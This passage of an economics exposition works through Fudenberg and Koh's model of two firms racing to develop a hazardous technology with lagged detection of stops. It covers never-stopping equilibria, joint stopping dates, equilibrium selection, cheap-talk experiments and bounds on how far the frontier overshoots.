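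A firm that receives a signal, which neither firm expected, believes that its rival stopped at $a$, the moment of detection. The score contest with a rising hazard and $\gamma=1$ shows how much this belief can matter before $\tau^R$. Suppose one firm stops at the start and the other detects this at date 2. If the second firm knew the true date, it would stop immediately, because its best stopping date, 1.91, has already passed. But it believes the stop has only just happened, so it thinks it faces a stronger competitor and continues until 2.79, and the firm that stopped first bears the extra delay.

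Of all the beliefs a firm could hold, this one produces the latest response, so it is the least favourable to a firm considering stopping first. If the rival instead dated the stop too early, it might respond sooner than a fully informed firm would. Stopping first could then be worth more than $V_S$, which would be a problem for the proof.

The belief is also slightly odd when detection is slow, because a firm that thought accidental stops equally likely at all past dates would expect the stop it had just detected to have happened well in the past. But the belief affects behaviour only before $\tau^R$, which is zero in the constant-hazard race, so it has no effect there.

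### Why no deviation pays

A firm that has received a signal faces a rival that will not move again, so it only has to solve the frozen-rival problem. Given its belief, the unique best response is $\chi(a)$.

A firm without a signal at date $t$ gets $V_R(t)$ if it follows its strategy. Its alternative is to stop at some later date $\sigma$. Planning to respond to a signal adds nothing, because a rival that never stops never triggers one.

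If the firm does stop at $\sigma$, its rival detects this at some date $a\ge\sigma$ and stops at $\chi(a)$. That is no earlier than the response of a rival that knew the true date, since $\chi$ never decreases and $\chi(a)$ is never before $a$. Later stops by the rival hurt the stopped firm, so from $\sigma$ on it gets at most $V_S(\sigma,\omega)$. The whole plan is therefore worth at most

$$W_t(\sigma)=\int_t^\sigma\phi(t,s)\,\pi(s,s)\,ds+\phi(t,\sigma)\,V_S(\sigma,\omega).$$

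The race value splits at $\sigma$ in the same way:

$$V_R(t)=\int_t^\sigma\phi(t,s)\,\pi(s,s)\,ds+\phi(t,\sigma)\,V_R(\sigma).$$

Up to $\sigma$ the two plans earn exactly the same, so subtracting one line from the other gives

$$W_t(\sigma)=V_R(t)+\phi(t,\sigma)\,\big[V_S(\sigma,\omega)-V_R(\sigma)\big].$$

Racing until $\sigma$ and then stopping yields the value of racing forever plus a discounted multiple of the gain from stopping at $\sigma$. When $\omega<\bar\omega$, that gain is not positive at any date, so no stopping date beats racing forever. Choosing randomly among dates doesn't either, because its payoff is an average of theirs.

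Suppose the detection rate in the constant-hazard race is 0.05, so the mean lag is 20 units of time. Stopping now is worth 1.07, stopping after one unit is worth 1.13, stopping after three units is worth 1.17, and never stopping is worth 1.18. Postponing helps because stopping is a losing move, and the longer the firm waits, the less likely it is to survive to make that move. The differences are small compared with the 10 that both firms would get from stopping together, but neither firm can bring about a joint stop alone.

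The condition $\omega<\bar\omega$ is sufficient for the never-stopping equilibrium. If $\omega$ is above $\bar\omega$ and the date at which stopping becomes worthwhile is later than $\tau^R$, both firms racing forever is not an equilibrium, because the rival would respond to a signal at once under any belief. Fudenberg and Koh also show that some perfect Bayesian equilibrium exists at every positive detection rate when $\tau^R$ is finite. They note that where the never-stopping equilibrium exists, equilibria with finite stopping dates also exist.

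### Where the perfect-monitoring argument breaks

The argument fails at the step that assumes stopping at $\tau^R$ is worth $\pi(\tau^R,\tau^R)/r$. With a detection lag, stopping then is worth only $V_S(\tau^R,\omega)$, which may be less than the race value.

For a related reason, subgame perfection rules out a threat to keep racing whatever firm 1 does only if firm 2 can see firm 1 stop. A visible stop puts firm 2 in a new situation, where its strategy must again be optimal. When stops are hidden, firm 2 has the same information just before and just after firm 1 stops, so its strategy must prescribe the same action at both moments, and continuing is optimal given its beliefs.

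So the equilibrium contains no empty threat. Past $\tau^R$, firm 2 would stop if it knew that firm 1 had stopped, and firm 1 knows this. Firm 1 keeps going because, if it stopped, it would have to wait for firm 2 to find out. Nor can firm 1 count on firm 2 to grow suspicious during the wait. Firm 2 never expected to detect a stop, so it learns nothing from not detecting one, however much time passes.

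### "Forever" is a plan

In this equilibrium, disaster occurs with probability one, because the hazard becomes positive and never falls afterwards, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. A finite $\tau^R$ is enough to guarantee a positive hazard, because the hazard at $\tau^R$ is at least the proportional gain from scaling, which is positive.

Never stopping is therefore the firms' plan for as long as they are in business. With a constant hazard of 1, disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Only 5% of races last three units, and about one in 22,000 lasts ten.

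Both firms know this when they choose their strategies, so they expect to be ruined. Continuing still maximises each firm's expected profit, because the race value includes what a firm earns before the disaster. A firm that stopped alone would face the same hazard until its rival noticed, and would earn less in the meantime. The certainty of ruin also depends on the assumption that the hazard never falls. If firms learned to make the frontier safe quickly enough, the accumulated hazard could stay finite, and some races would go on forever without a disaster.

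### Wars of attrition and repeated games

Fudenberg and Koh compare the race past $\tau^R$ to a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give up first. They trace the continuous-time version of this contest to Maynard Smith's 1974 work on animal conflicts. The resemblance appears only when there is a detection lag, because the firm that stops second then gets ahead before it notices that its rival has stopped. If detection is instant, a firm past $\tau^R$ gains nothing by stopping second, since both stop at the same level.

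In a standard war of attrition, a contestant who expects the other never to give up should leave at once, because leaving ends its own losses. A firm that leaves the technology race, however, still bears the hazard until its rival leaves too. Leaving first gives it no relief in the meantime, so never stopping can be the best response to a rival that never stops, and both sides can hold out forever.

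Economists have studied slow observation mostly in repeated games, where players face the same choice repeatedly. The folk theorem for such games holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) extends the theorem to random lags in two settings, using strategies in which players wait to respond until all the relevant signals have very probably arrived. In the first setting, a player either sees an almost perfect signal of each past action or never sees one. In the second, players receive imperfect public signals late and can talk at the end of each period. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the theorem to fixed, finite delays and gives an example in which the set of equilibria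 shrinks for some discount factors. In these games, lags make cooperation harder for impatient players, but patient players can still cooperate.

Patience helps in the technology race too. In the constant-hazard example, $\bar\omega$ is proportional to the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles the longest mean lag at which stopping first is still worthwhile. But waiting for signals does little harm in a repeated game only because the game has not changed when they arrive. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) studies games in which play can move to a different state before the delay ends, so the delayed responses have to be scheduled more carefully. In the race, the state always changes during the lag. The frontier advances, the firm that stopped falls behind for good, and a disaster may occur, with a probability that does not depend on how patient the firms are. A firm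 that has stopped also can no longer reward or punish its rival, so it depends entirely on the rival wanting to stop.

Irreversibility also has an advantage. Suppose the assurance game were repeated, with each firm choosing every month whether to develop or pause. Both firms developing every month would be an equilibrium even if each could see the other perfectly, because a firm that paused alone would lose that month's profit and change nothing. In the race, if one firm makes a permanent, visible stop past $\tau^R$, its rival can do no better than to stop too. When detection is slow, the stop is still permanent, but the firm that stops may not survive long enough for its rival to respond.

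## The worst equilibrium and those with finite stopping dates

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh call the never-stopping equilibrium the "worst" one and claim that equilibria with finite stopping dates survive. They do not define "worst" or prove the claim there. For the race with exponential profits and a constant hazard, direct calculation can supply both the definition and the proof.

### What "worst" means

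In an equilibrium where neither firm ever stops, disaster is certain, so no other equilibrium can make it more likely. No other equilibrium can take the frontier further either.

The never-stopping equilibrium is also the worst for the firms' own profits. Suppose firm 1 ignores every signal and develops forever. At date $s$ its technology is at level $s$ and its rival's is at most $s$, so its profit is at least $\pi(s,s)$. Firm 1 is itself at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard whatever its rival does. With $\phi(0,s)$ again standing for the value at the start of a unit of profit at date $s$,

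$$U_1(\infty,\tau_2)=\int_0^\infty\phi(0,s)\,\pi\big(s,\min(s,\tau_2)\big)\,ds\;\ge\;\int_0^\infty\phi(0,s)\,\pi(s,s)\,ds=V_R(0).$$

Any firm can therefore secure the race value $V_R$ by racing forever, at any detection rate and against any rival. No equilibrium can give it less, because it would switch to racing. A rival that never stops can also limit the firm to $V_R$, since stopping against such a rival yields less than racing. This makes $V_R$ the firm's minmax payoff, which is what both firms get in the never-stopping equilibrium.

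Every other equilibrium outcome is strictly better for at least one firm. If either firm ever stops, one must stop first, without having received a signal. The other could then keep racing against a rival that has stopped and earn more than $V_R$, so its equilibrium payoff must also exceed $V_R$.

In this case the rankings by profit and by risk agree, but they can differ. In the earlier score contest with a rising hazard, the firms would do best to agree to stop at 1.01, which is worth 5.27 to each and carries a 22% chance of disaster. Stopping at the start would be worth 5 and carry no risk, so an outsider who would suffer in a disaster but has no share in the profits would prefer it. The never-stopping equilibrium is the worst by both profit and risk.

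### Joint stops at any date

In the earlier constant-hazard race, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.1$, the critical detection rate $\bar\omega$ is 1/15. At or below that rate, in equilibrium the firms can either race forever or stop together at any date $T \ge 0$.

Each firm develops until $T$ and then stops. If it detects a stop before $T$, or finds itself still developing after $T$, it stops at once. Fudenberg and Koh mention joint stops at later dates in another footnote, about a variant of the game in which each firm thinks its rival may be committed to racing forever, whatever it sees. The computation they refer to covers a firm that stops too late, so a firm that stops too early needs a separate check.

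A firm that is still developing after $T$ believes that its rival stopped at $T$. It is then alone at the frontier, where further development raises its profit at a proportional rate of 0.5 and exposes it to a hazard of 1. If it stops at $T$, it gets 10 times its profit at $T$. If it continues until it detects its rival's stop, which it does at a rate of 0.05, it expects only 2.31 times that profit. The firm therefore prefers to stop on time, even without the threat of punishment by its rival.

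Now suppose the firm considers stopping when there is still a time $m$ to go before $T$. If it keeps to the plan, both firms race for $m$ and then stop, which is worth

$$J(m)=V_R+\Big(\frac1r-V_R\Big)e^{-\delta m},\qquad \delta=r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta .$$

If it stops now, its rival goes on until it detects the stop or reaches $T$, whichever comes first. With $X$ for the detection lag, stopping now is worth

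$$S(m)=V_S(0)+\Big(\frac1r-V_S(0)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho\min(X,m)}\big],\qquad \rho=r+\lambda+\beta .$$

Since the lag is exponential, the expectation equals $\big(\omega+\rho e^{-(\omega+\rho)m}\big)/(\omega+\rho)$. Subtracting one value from the other gives

$$J(m)-S(m)=\big[V_R-V_S(\omega)\big]+\Big(\frac1r-V_R\Big)e^{-\delta m}-\frac{\rho}{\omega+\rho}\Big(\frac1r-V_S(0)\Big)e^{-(\omega+\rho)m}.$$

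When no time is left, the difference is zero. With a little time left it is positive and grows at rate $\alpha/r$, because the rival will keep moving the frontier until $T$ anyway, so a firm that continues improves its technology at no extra risk. The last term decays faster than the one before it, so the difference rises to a single peak and then falls towards $V_R-V_S(\omega)$. At or below the critical rate that limit is not negative, so the difference is positive for every $m>0$ and a firm never gains by stopping early. Racing a while longer and then stopping before $T$ fails for the same reason, since it only delays the loss from stopping early.

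The table gives payoffs at the start of the race when the detection rate is 0.05.

| Common stopping date | Probability of disaster | Payoff from keeping to the date | Payoff from stopping at the start instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 63% | 4.95 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 86% | 2.79 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Never | 100% | 1.18 | 1.07 |

Under perfect monitoring, only the first row would be an equilibrium. Slow detection adds the never-stopping equilibrium and a range of late joint stops, some of which are nearly as bad as never stopping. For example, firms that plan to stop together at date 10 will almost certainly not survive until then. Equilibria with finite stopping dates still exist under slow detection, but this is reassuring only if the dates are early.

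The calculation depends on the constant hazard. In a race with a positive frozen-rival threshold $\tau^R$, the firms cannot plan a joint stop before $\tau^R$, for the same reason as under perfect monitoring. If $\tau^R$ is infinite, no joint stop is possible, so the footnote's claim requires a finite $\tau^R$.

### One silence, two readings

Suppose a firm has reached date $T+1$ without receiving a signal. In the never-stopping equilibrium, it concludes that its rival is still racing and continues. In the equilibrium with a joint stop at $T$, it concludes that its rival has stopped but the signal has not yet arrived, so it stops too.

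Both readings obey Bayes' rule. A firm applies the rule to what it expects of its rival, and that expectation differs between the two equilibria. If the rival's strategy is to stop at $T$, a firm that has overrun $T$ by mistake remains sure that the rival stopped, because its own mistake is not evidence about the rival.

A firm with the wrong expectation about its rival learns little from silence. At a detection rate of 0.05, the firm has a 95% chance of hearing nothing in the first unit of time after its rival stops, and it is certain to hear nothing if its rival is still racing. One unit of silence therefore barely helps it tell the two cases apart, and developing during that unit carries a 63% risk of disaster. If the firm keeps developing until it detects a stop, and its rival has in fact stopped, the signal arrives before disaster in only about 5% of cases.

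### Possible, likely, unavoidable

Fudenberg and Koh's proposition shows that ruin is possible when both firms act sensibly given what they expect, but not that ruin is likely or that the firms cannot avoid it.

Disaster is avoidable in the constant-hazard race, because both firms stopping at the start is an equilibrium. In some other versions of the race, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Neither firm stops in the score contest with a constant hazard of 0.5, even under perfect monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh find the same when each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a committed racer, which never stops whatever it sees.

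The likelihood of ruin depends on which equilibrium the firms play, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one they will play. Counting equilibria does not help either, since for every date there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop on that date, and most of those dates are late. Even a firm that felt sure its rival was willing to stop eventually would have reason to worry about when it would stop.

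### Which equilibrium would firms choose?

A smaller game shows what is at stake. Each firm either stops now or waits, which means that it develops until it detects a stop and then stops. At a detection rate of 0.05, a firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival stops now | Rival waits for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 1.07 |
| Firm waits for a signal | 2.31 | 1.18 |

Both stopping and both waiting are equilibria. A firm that waits while its rival stops gives up 7.69, while a firm that stops when its rival waits gives up only 0.11. If $q$ is the probability that the rival stops now, stopping is better when

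$$q\,(10-2.31)>(1-q)\,(1.18-1.07),$$

which, without the rounding, means a probability above about 1.35%. A firm that thought there was one chance in fifty of its rival stopping would do better to stop. It could also wait briefly and then stop without a signal, and allowing for such plans raises the threshold to about 1.75%.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance are the two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988, accounts for uncertainty about the other player. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice does better against an opponent who decides by tossing a fair coin. Against such an opponent, stopping is worth 5.54 on average and waiting is worth 1.74, so the joint stop is risk-dominant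 as well as payoff-dominant.

The never-stopping equilibrium looks fragile here because the hazard is large. Suppose the hazard falls from 1 to 0.51, just above the proportional gain of 0.5, and nothing else changes. Both firms stopping is still worth 10 to each, and both waiting is worth only 2.78. But a firm that waits while its rival stops now gets 9.38, because running alone at the frontier for a while loses it little, and a firm that stops alone gets 1.65. Stopping is then better only if the rival stops with probability above 64%, so waiting is risk-dominant. In a race with a rising hazard, the hazard is only slightly above the gain just after $\tau^R$. If the comparison carries over, firms would find it hardest to trust each other at the earliest dates on which they could stop together.

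Economists disagree about whether to use payoff dominance or risk dominance when the two conflict. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but in 1995 Harsanyi switched to risk dominance alone. In the laboratory, people who cannot talk mostly follow risk dominance. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play three games in which the equilibrium that was better for everyone was also riskier. Without communication, pairs reached it in 13% to 21% of cases, and less often in later rounds. These students could learn what others tended to do over ten rounds with changing partners, but two firms in a race that ends with a stop or a disaster get no such practice.

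The small game also leaves out a rival that plans to stop later. If a firm expects its rival to stop one unit of time from now, waiting to stop together is worth 4.95 and stopping now is worth 3.27. Two firms willing to stop may each keep going because they think the other plans to stop later. A public stopping date would remove that doubt if the firms believed it.

### Would announcing a date be enough?

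Suppose a firm announces that it will stop at date $T$ and invites its rival to do the same. Economists call this cheap talk because the announcement is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) proposes two tests of whether such a message is credible. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

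The announcement is self-committing, because a firm that expects its rival to believe it and stop gets 10 by stopping too and 2.31 by going on. But it is not self-signalling, because a firm would make the same announcement whether it intended to stop or go on. If the rival stops, the firm's payoff rises from 1.07 to 10 if it intends to stop, and from 1.18 to 2.31 if it intends to go on.

Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Aumann's example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 8. Each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". The argument helped turn Harsanyi away from payoff dominance.

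Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do much to bring about cooperation. A speaker who expects to be believed has no reason to lie, because keeping the promise is worth 9 and breaking it 8. Farrell had argued in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if players decide what to do before choosing their words, but that it is much less clear whether it holds if they speak first, raising each other's expectations, and then decide.

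Theory alone cannot settle this, because ignoring all talk is always consistent with equilibrium. If each firm treats the other's announcements as noise, neither has a reason to make them informative, and never stopping remains an equilibrium however much they talk. Baliga and Morris (1998), in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, prove a related limit for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. If a player's preference over the opponent's action does not depend on the player's own action or type, talk cannot add any equilibrium outcomes. In the race with known payoffs, though, the joint stop is already an equilibrium without talk, so an announcement only has to help the firms choose it.

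Two experiments on games like Aumann's reached very different results. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students in Manchester announce their intentions to each other by computer before choosing. In a game where a player who held back did not care what the other did, talk raised the share of pairs reaching the best outcome from 2% to 70%. When the experimenters changed the payoffs for holding back so that each player always wanted the other to cooperate, talk raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even after both players announced they would cooperate, fewer than half did. Mismatches, in which one cooperated and the other did not, rose from 27% to 47%.

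Charness let one player in each pair send a written message, and pairs reached the best outcome in 86% of cases. One of the three games required the same level of trust as the Manchester game with the changed payoffs, since in both, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates with probability above 7/8. So risk does not explain the gap. The number of speakers is not an obvious explanation either, because two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues on a different coordination game. The two results leave open how much an announcement by a firm would achieve.

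Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma in the same way, to test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised cooperation 79% of the time and kept that promise 12% of the time. A technology race has the same structure when a firm wants to continue even after its rival has stopped, so announcements in such a race would probably be just as unreliable.

In another variant of the experiment, senders had to choose their action before writing their message. The results were not dramatically different from those without messages, much as Farrell had suggested. A firm that announces it has already stopped is in a similar position to these senders, because it makes the claim after its decision, and its rival cannot check the claim until the signal arrives. A promise to stop on a future date comes before the decision, so on this evidence the rival is more likely to believe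 it.

The race also requires less trust than the laboratory games. Students in Manchester who had exchanged promises were right to be wary, since they needed promises to be kept 7/8 of the time and fewer than half were. In the constant-hazard race with a hazard of 1, a firm needs only about a 2% probability that its rival will keep its promise, so a rate like Manchester's would be far more than enough. With a hazard of 0.51, it needs at least 64%, and the Manchester rate would fall short.

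## Stops are detected quickly

In the constant-hazard race, payoffs per unit of current profit are the same at every date. So when the detection rate is above the critical rate $\bar\omega$, stopping first is better than racing forever at every date, and the never-stopping equilibrium no longer exists. Fudenberg and Koh prove the stronger result that in every equilibrium of this race, including those in which firms choose their stopping dates at random, both firms stop in finite time with probability one.

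### Why both firms stop in the end

The proof must allow for random plans. Suppose that in some equilibrium there is a 5% chance that neither firm would ever stop first, and that at a late date firm 1 is still developing and has received no signal. Its rival may have stopped without being detected, may still be racing but due to stop later, or may be racing with no intention of ever stopping first. As the race goes on, the chance that the rival is due to stop later shrinks to zero because fewer of its possible stopping dates remain, but the chance that it will never stop first does not shrink in this way.

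Firm 1 could instead stop at this late date whenever it would otherwise have continued until a signal arrived. If the rival has already stopped, firm 1 loses nothing, since the hazard exceeds its proportional gain from scaling. If the rival would never have stopped first, firm 1 gains $V_S(\omega)-V_R$. With the standard numbers ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, $\lambda=1$, $r=0.1$) and a detection rate of 0.5, that is $3.24-1.18$, or about 2.07 times its current profit. Firm 1 loses by stopping only if the rival would have stopped later anyway, and it then loses at most $10-3.24=6.76$. Stopping is therefore better once the rival is more than 3.3 times as likely never to stop first as to stop later. This always happens eventually, so firm 1 would deviate from its plan and the supposed equilibrium fails. Once one firm has stopped, the other eventually detects it and stops too.

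A finite stopping date can still be very late. At a detection rate of 0.07, just above $\bar\omega=1/15$, the gain from stopping is only 0.02 and the possible loss is 8.80, so the same calculation requires a ratio of about 425. The theorem also concerns the dates when the firms plan to stop, and a disaster may happen before then.

### Each firm would rather stop second

Stopping first now beats racing forever, but stopping second is better still. A firm that keeps developing beside a rival that has just stopped, and stops when it detects this, expects

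$$V_W(\omega)=\frac{r+\omega}{r(\omega+r+\lambda-\alpha)}$$

per unit of current profit. At a detection rate of 0.5 this is 5.45, compared with 3.24 for the firm that stopped first.

When detection is fast, the difference has a simple form. Compared with a joint stop, the first firm to stop loses $(\lambda+\beta)/r$ for each unit of time its rival continues, from the hazard and from the rival's progress. The rival loses only $(\lambda-\alpha)/r$, because its own technology improves meanwhile. The lag averages $1/\omega$, so the prize for outlasting the rival is

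$$V_W(\omega)-V_S(\omega)\approx\frac{\alpha+\beta}{r\omega}.$$

With the standard numbers, the approximate prize is $7.5/\omega$. The approximation is good at a detection rate of 100, where it gives 0.075 and the exact prize is 0.074, but poor at slow rates. At a rate of 0.5, it gives 15, while the exact prize is 2.21.

The technology race resembles a war of attrition with a much smaller prize than usual. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of two firms in a declining market, each of which would do better alone than sharing the market. The firm that outlasts its competitor has the market to itself until it chooses to leave. In the technology race, the developer that outlasts its rival gets only the lead it can build before it learns that the rival has stopped, and then it wants to stop too.

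A second difference is that if both firms stop at the same moment, each gets 10, which is more than either would get by winning, that is, by stopping second. This rules out an equilibrium found in many wars of attrition, in which one side gives up at once because the other is sure to hold out. If firm 2 knew that firm 1 would stop at the start, firm 2 would stop at the start too. A firm holds out only if it is unsure when its rival will stop, or expects the rival to stop later.

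### Why the delay is of order $1/\omega$

While both firms hold out, each loses value at the rate

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r}$$

per unit of time, measured against stopping together now. The hazard and the rival's progress reduce the value of a later joint stop, and the firm's own progress makes up only part of the loss. This cost does not depend on how fast firms detect stops, whereas the prize for outlasting the rival shrinks in proportion to the detection lag.

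Suppose each firm stops at random, at a rate $h$. By holding out for a short time $dt$, a firm pays $(\lambda-\alpha+\beta)\,dt/r$ and has a chance $h\,dt$ of winning the prize. It is willing to hold out only if the two balance:

$$h\,\frac{\alpha+\beta}{r\omega}\approx\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\approx\omega\,\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With the standard numbers, the last fraction is 1, so each firm must stop at a rate of about $\omega$, and the first stop comes after about half a mean detection lag. If the rival stopped at a lower rate, waiting for it to stop would not be worthwhile.

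This balance is accurate only to an order of magnitude. It leaves out the chance that the rival has already stopped without being detected, which makes stopping more attractive, and it assumes that the rival's stopping rate is constant.

Joint stops allow an exact calculation. At or below $\bar\omega$, the firms could plan a joint stop at any date, however late. Above it, a firm facing a long wait would rather stop now and let the rival find out. With a time $m$ left before the planned date, the value of keeping to the plan, $J(m)$, and the value of stopping now, $S(m)$, have the same formulas as under slow detection. As $m$ grows, $J(m)$ falls towards $V_R$ and $S(m)$ towards $V_S(\omega)$, which is now the higher value. The curves cross once at a positive $m$, and the crossing is the latest date on which the firms can plan to stop together. For the standard numbers:

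| Detection rate | Mean lag | Latest joint stop | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 7.10 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.35 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.48 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1% |

Crossing $\bar\omega therefore changes little at first. At a rate of 0.07, the firms can no longer both race forever, but they can still agree on a stopping date that they have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching. The worst joint stop becomes fairly safe only at much faster rates.

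For fast detection, the latest date can be read off from the two costs. Waiting until the planned date costs a firm about $7.5m$. Stopping now costs it 12.5 for each unit of time the rival continues, which is $(1-e^{-\omega m})/\omega$ on average because the rival stops at the planned date in any case. Setting the costs equal gives

$$12.5\,(1-e^{-\omega m})=7.5\,\omega m,$$

whose positive solution is $\omega m\approx1.13$. The latest joint stop is thus about 1.13 mean lags after the start.

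### A bound for every equilibrium

Joint stops are only one kind of equilibrium, and a constant hazard is only one kind of race. Fudenberg and Koh's general result limits how far the frontier can pass the frozen-rival threshold $\tau^R$ in any equilibrium. The result needs $\tau^R$ to be finite and a tail condition on what happens afterwards. Define

$$\kappa_0=\inf_{t\ge\tau^R}\big|D_j\log\pi(t,t)\big|,\qquad \Lambda_\infty=\sup_{u\ge t\ge\tau^R}\big\{\lambda(u)+|D_j\log\pi(t,u)|\big\}.$$

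Here $\kappa_0$ is the smallest proportional rate at which a rival's progress erodes a firm's profit when the two are level. $\Lambda_\infty$ is the largest combined rate of hazard and erosion that a firm can suffer after stopping first. The tail condition requires $\kappa_0>0$ and $\Lambda_\infty<\infty$. If it holds and the detection rate exceeds

$$\omega^{\rm cap}=\frac{e\,\Lambda_\infty(r+\Lambda_\infty)}{\kappa_0},$$

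then every equilibrium satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(\max_i\tau_i-\tau^R)^+\big]\;\le\;\frac1\omega+\frac{e\,\Lambda_\infty}{\kappa_0(\omega-\omega^{\rm cap})}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected overshoot, where overshoot counts as zero if the frontier stops before $\tau^R$. As detection becomes instant, the bound goes to zero and the ceiling from perfect monitoring applies again.

The July version gives the proof in the most detail. The proof compares stopping now with waiting, over successive short intervals. Suppose both firms are still developing at some date $t\ge\tau^R$, and let $M$ be the date of the first stop. A joint stop at $t$ would give each firm $\pi(t,t)/r$. A firm that stops alone loses at most a share $\Lambda_\infty$ of that value for each unit of time before the rival notices, so it keeps at least a share $1-\Lambda_\infty/\omega$.

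Waiting also has a cost. Even if both firms stop at the first possible moment after $M$, the delay reduces each firm's payoff at the rate

$$\varphi(t)=\lambda(t)-\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(t,t)$$

per unit of the joint-stop value. The derivative is the growth rate of a firm's profit when both firms advance together, which is its own proportional gain minus the erosion from its rival's progress. Past $\tau^R$ the hazard is at least as large as the firm's own gain, so $\varphi$ is at least $\kappa_0$. Later losses count for less, because of discounting and the chance of disaster, but over an interval of length $h=1/(r+\Lambda_\infty)$ their weight falls by a factor of $e$ at most.

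In equilibrium, a firm that continues must expect at least as much as it would get by stopping. The chance that the rival has already stopped unseen only favours stopping, so the inequality must hold even if the rival is known to be active. Combining the two estimates gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\min(M-t,\,h)\;\big|\;M\ge t\big]\;\le\;h\,\frac{\omega^{\rm cap}}{\omega}.$$

The chance that both firms get through a whole interval without stopping is therefore at most $\omega^{\rm cap}/\omega$. The same limit applies at the start of each later interval, so the chance of getting through $k$ intervals is at most $(\omega^{\rm cap}/\omega)^k$. Summing the expected time spent in each interval gives the second term of the bound. The first term, $1/\omega$, covers the time the other firm takes to notice the stop.

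### How tight is it?

In the constant-hazard race, $\kappa_0=\beta=0.25$ and $\Lambda_\infty=\lambda+\beta=1.25$, so $\omega^{\rm cap}$ is about 18.3, or about 275 times $\bar\omega$. If a unit of time is a year, stopping first becomes worthwhile once the mean lag falls to 15 years, but the bound applies only when the mean lag is under 20 days. At a detection rate of 100, which means a mean lag of less than four days, the expected overshoot is at most 0.18 and the probability of disaster is at most about 16%.

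Most of that gap comes from the proof. For this particular race both sides of the comparison are known exactly, so there is no need to cut time into intervals. With $\delta=r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta$ as before, equilibrium requires at every date before the first stop that

$$V_R+\Big(\frac1r-V_R\Big)\mathbb E\big[e^{-\delta(M-t)}\,\big|\,M\ge t\big]\;\ge\;V_S(\omega).$$

Write $G(t)$ for the probability that neither firm stops before $t$, and let $H(t)=\int_t^\infty e^{-\delta s}G(s)\,ds$. The condition then becomes

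$$H'(t)\le-\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}H(t),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1/r-V_S(\omega)}{1/r-V_R}.$$

Above $\bar\omega$, $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, so $H$ falls faster than $e^{-\delta t}$. This rules out any positive probability of racing forever. Integrating $G$ gives the expected date of the first stop:

$$\mathbb E[M]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda+\beta}{(\lambda-\alpha+\beta)(\omega-\bar\omega)}.$$

This bound holds at every detection rate above $\bar\omega$. At a rate of 100, the expected time of the first stop is at most 0.017. Detection adds another 0.01 on average, so the expected overshoot is at most 0.027, about a seventh of the general figure. At a rate of 0.1, the bound allows 50 units of time before the first stop and another 10 for detection, which is too long to protect against a disaster that takes one unit on average.

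The rate $\omega^{\rm cap}$ is thus a poor guide to how much monitoring the firms need. It even moves in the wrong direction as the technology becomes more dangerous. If the hazard rises from 1 to 10, $\bar\omega$ falls from 0.067 to 0.005 because racing forever becomes much less attractive, but $\omega^{\rm cap}$ rises from 18.3 to about 1,150. It rises because, in the proof, a lone stopper faces the full hazard, while the only loss counted from delay is competitive erosion, $\kappa_0$.

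### Where the tail condition fails

An unbounded hazard makes $\Lambda_\infty$ infinite, so the bound does not apply to the score contest with an exponentially growing hazard, even though stopping first eventually becomes worthwhile there at any positive detection rate. A hazard that levels off would satisfy this part of the condition, but a high plateau would again raise $\omega^{\rm cap}$.

The condition also fails if competitive losses fade. In the example where better technology lowers production costs, those costs approach zero, so a rival's further progress eventually barely reduces a firm's profit and $\kappa_0$ is zero. Delay is still harmful in that race, because the hazard persists while the gain from scaling disappears.

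This second failure is easy to repair. The proof uses $\kappa_0$ only to keep $\varphi$, the cost of joint delay, away from zero, so the smallest value of $\varphi$ past $\tau^R$ could replace it. In the production-cost example, with a constant hazard of 0.5 and the paper's other numbers, $\varphi$ is 0.25 at $\tau^R$ and rises towards 0.5. With a discount rate of 0.1, the repaired version applies at detection rates above about 6.9. In the standard constant-hazard race, the same change lowers $\omega^{\rm cap}$ from 18.3 to 6.1.

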